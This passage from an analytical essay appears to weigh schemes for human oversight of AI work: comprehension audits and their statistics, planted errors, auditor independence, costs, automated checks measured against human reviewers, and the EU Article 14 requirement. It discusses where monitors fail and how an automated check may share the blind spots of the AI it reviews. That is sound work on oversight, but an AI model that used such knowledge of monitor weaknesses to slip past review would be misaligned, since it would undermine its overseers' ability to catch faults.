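Bodkin and colleagues regard 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget. If 25% of a company's work would fail an audit, the auditors would almost certainly find at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, their chance of finding one would be 58%. Seventeen passes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%. To find rarer failures, the auditors would have to rely on warning signs, such as large changes that few people had reviewed.

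Tracking a decline takes many more audits than finding one failure. A company would need nearly 100 audits in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 25%. The scheme is therefore better at detecting widespread loss of understanding than at measuring gradual change.

An audit of how well a team understands its code doesn't measure how many errors the team catches, since people can explain code well and still have missed a bug in it. But planted errors test only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, while an examiner can follow up a vague answer and discover that nobody knows why the AI made a particular choice. The prospect of an audit could also make people read more carefully, as Mosier's accountability experiment suggests.

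Auditors may be reluctant to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be a legal requirement for outside audits in which the company does not choose the auditor. They acknowledge that nobody has tried comprehension audits and that the grading rules need testing, so they suggest starting with a pilot in which a failure would not block a release.

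### Cost, lack of trials and the case for automated checks

The cost of these schemes varies widely. Planting 20 errors among 10,000 outputs adds 0.2% to the reviewers' reading, though someone must design realistic errors and make sure none reaches a customer. A second reviewer for every output roughly doubles the cost of review. Comprehension audits need experts who know a company's systems almost as well as its own staff, and Bodkin and colleagues doubt that the audits would be easy to extend beyond the leading AI developers. The expensive schemes make sense where a missed fault could do great damage, but for routine work they can cost more than the faults would.

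The benefits are less certain than the drawbacks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. So there is little evidence about which of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would help reviewers catch more errors in an ordinary workplace, or for how long. This is a reason to introduce the proposals in some teams first and compare how many planted errors those teams and others catch, especially before a law makes any of the proposals compulsory.

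A stronger objection is that the money would be better spent on automated checks. In Anthropic's test, an automated check stopped 89% of dangerous commands and did not get worse over a session, while paid testers stopped about 14%. If a check that good screened the 50 monthly faults in the earlier example, it would miss only five or six, while people reviewing alone would miss 10 even at their best. Restoring reviewers' attention would then matter much less, particularly if they also struggled with the faults the check missed, as Anthropic's testers did.

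That calculation uses a result for clearly dangerous commands, and an automated check may do worse on subtler faults or share the blind spots of the AI it reviews. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone has shown that the review is adequate. That standard is reasonable for work that could make future AI systems unsafe, but it should apply to human review too. An organisation can test its reviewers and its automated check on the same planted errors, and repeat the test whenever the AI system changes.

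Automated checks could not fully replace human oversight of high-risk systems in the EU, because Article 14 requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee them. A deployer could still have software check every output and people focus on the cases where errors are most common or most harmful.
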